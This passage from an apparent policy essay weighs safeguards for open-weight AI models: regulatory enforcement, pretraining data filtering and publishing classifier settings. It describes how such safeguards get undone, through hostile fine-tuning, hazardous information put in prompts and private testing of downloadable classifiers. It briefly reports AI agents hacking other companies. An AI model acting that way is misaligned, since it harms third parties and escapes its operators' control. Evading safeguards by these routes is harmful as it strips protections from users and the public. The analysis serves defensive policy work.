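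Nobody seems to have publicly enforced any of these terms against an open-weight or modified model. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, but the Commission hasn't published the list, so it may include open-weight developers.

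The first known investigation concerns closed models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI Office inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that conduct. It may be years before anyone knows how the rules on modification work in practice.

### Safeguards inside the weights

When operators can leave out a runtime control, developers can try to build protection into the model itself. The usual way is to train the model to refuse, but it still has the knowledge behind the refused answer. Filtering the training data is more thorough. The developer removes documents about subjects such as dangerous viruses before training, so the model never learns the material and an attacker would have to teach it.

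*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models trained on filtered data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after initial training withstood. The effort needed to undo a safeguard is also a kind of operating range. A developer could publish it for any open model, and an outsider could check it.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, so fine-tuning on 300 million would use less than 0.03% as many. A determined group could afford that if it could find suitable data. An amateur probably couldn't, so filtering may stop many potential attackers but not the most capable ones.

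Capabilities removed by filtering training data may be harder to restore in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. These models had 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models got worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, and undoing it took more resources. The result is encouraging, but the largest model had less than 1% of GLM-5.3's parameters, and the paper calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

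Filtering has known weaknesses. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool can partly undo the safeguard without fine-tuning. Filtering also leaves a lot of hazardous knowledge behind. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. The version it trained for misuse was still strong at answering written questions about biological threats. That version performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model overall, but OpenAI didn't compare it with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so the effect of filtering on that gap is unknown.

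The third problem is that some dangerous skills don't come from a removable set of documents. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on building exploits, and because both use the same base model, the gain came from later training alone. Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than the company expected. Filtering the initial training data might have slowed the growth, but hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

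Filtering is also much less flexible than a classifier. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier within weeks of finding that it blocked too many harmless questions, but a virologist who needs knowledge that a developer filtered out has to wait for another model or retrain the existing one. It is probably best for developers of open models to filter a narrow set of the most dangerous material and leave more debatable cases to runtime controls that careful operators can adjust.

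### Publishing settings for open models

Operators of open models have a strong case for asking developers to publish settings. The developer of a closed model chooses the threshold itself, using tests that customers never see, but a small company that installs gpt-oss-safeguard has to choose its own, often with no labelled examples and no safety team. If OpenAI published precision and recall for a few sample policies at each level of reasoning effort, thousands of operators could start from a reasonable setting, check it on their own traffic and share corrections.

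Someone who runs the model privately can leave the classifier out, so they gain nothing from knowing its best setting. For such users, this weakens the usual objection that published settings help people who want the control gone. Some details are more sensitive. A steering vector shows where a behaviour is represented inside the model, which could help someone weaken a safeguard trained into the weights, so a developer has more reason to be careful about publishing the vector than its strength.

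The objection is stronger where an attacker targets someone else's service, because anyone can download a public classifier and test attacks on it privately without risking an account. Anthropic could at least watch for repeated attempts on Fable 5, but a platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can't see these private tests. Releasing the classifier creates most of this risk, and publishing its average error rates adds little. Publishing a platform's exact policy wording would add more, because the attacker could then copy the whole setup. OpenAI should therefore publish general performance, but each platform should not disclose its own policy or any private first-stage threshold.

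Developers could also ship safeguards that are on by default. GLM-5.3 runs at maximum reasoning effort unless an operator chooses otherwise, and *GLM-5.3* states this in a short note on serving the model. A developer could likewise ship a classifier that runs at a tested setting, and list its safe operating range and the results at other settings in the same note. Anyone could still turn the classifier off, but it would run for operators who never thought about safeguards.
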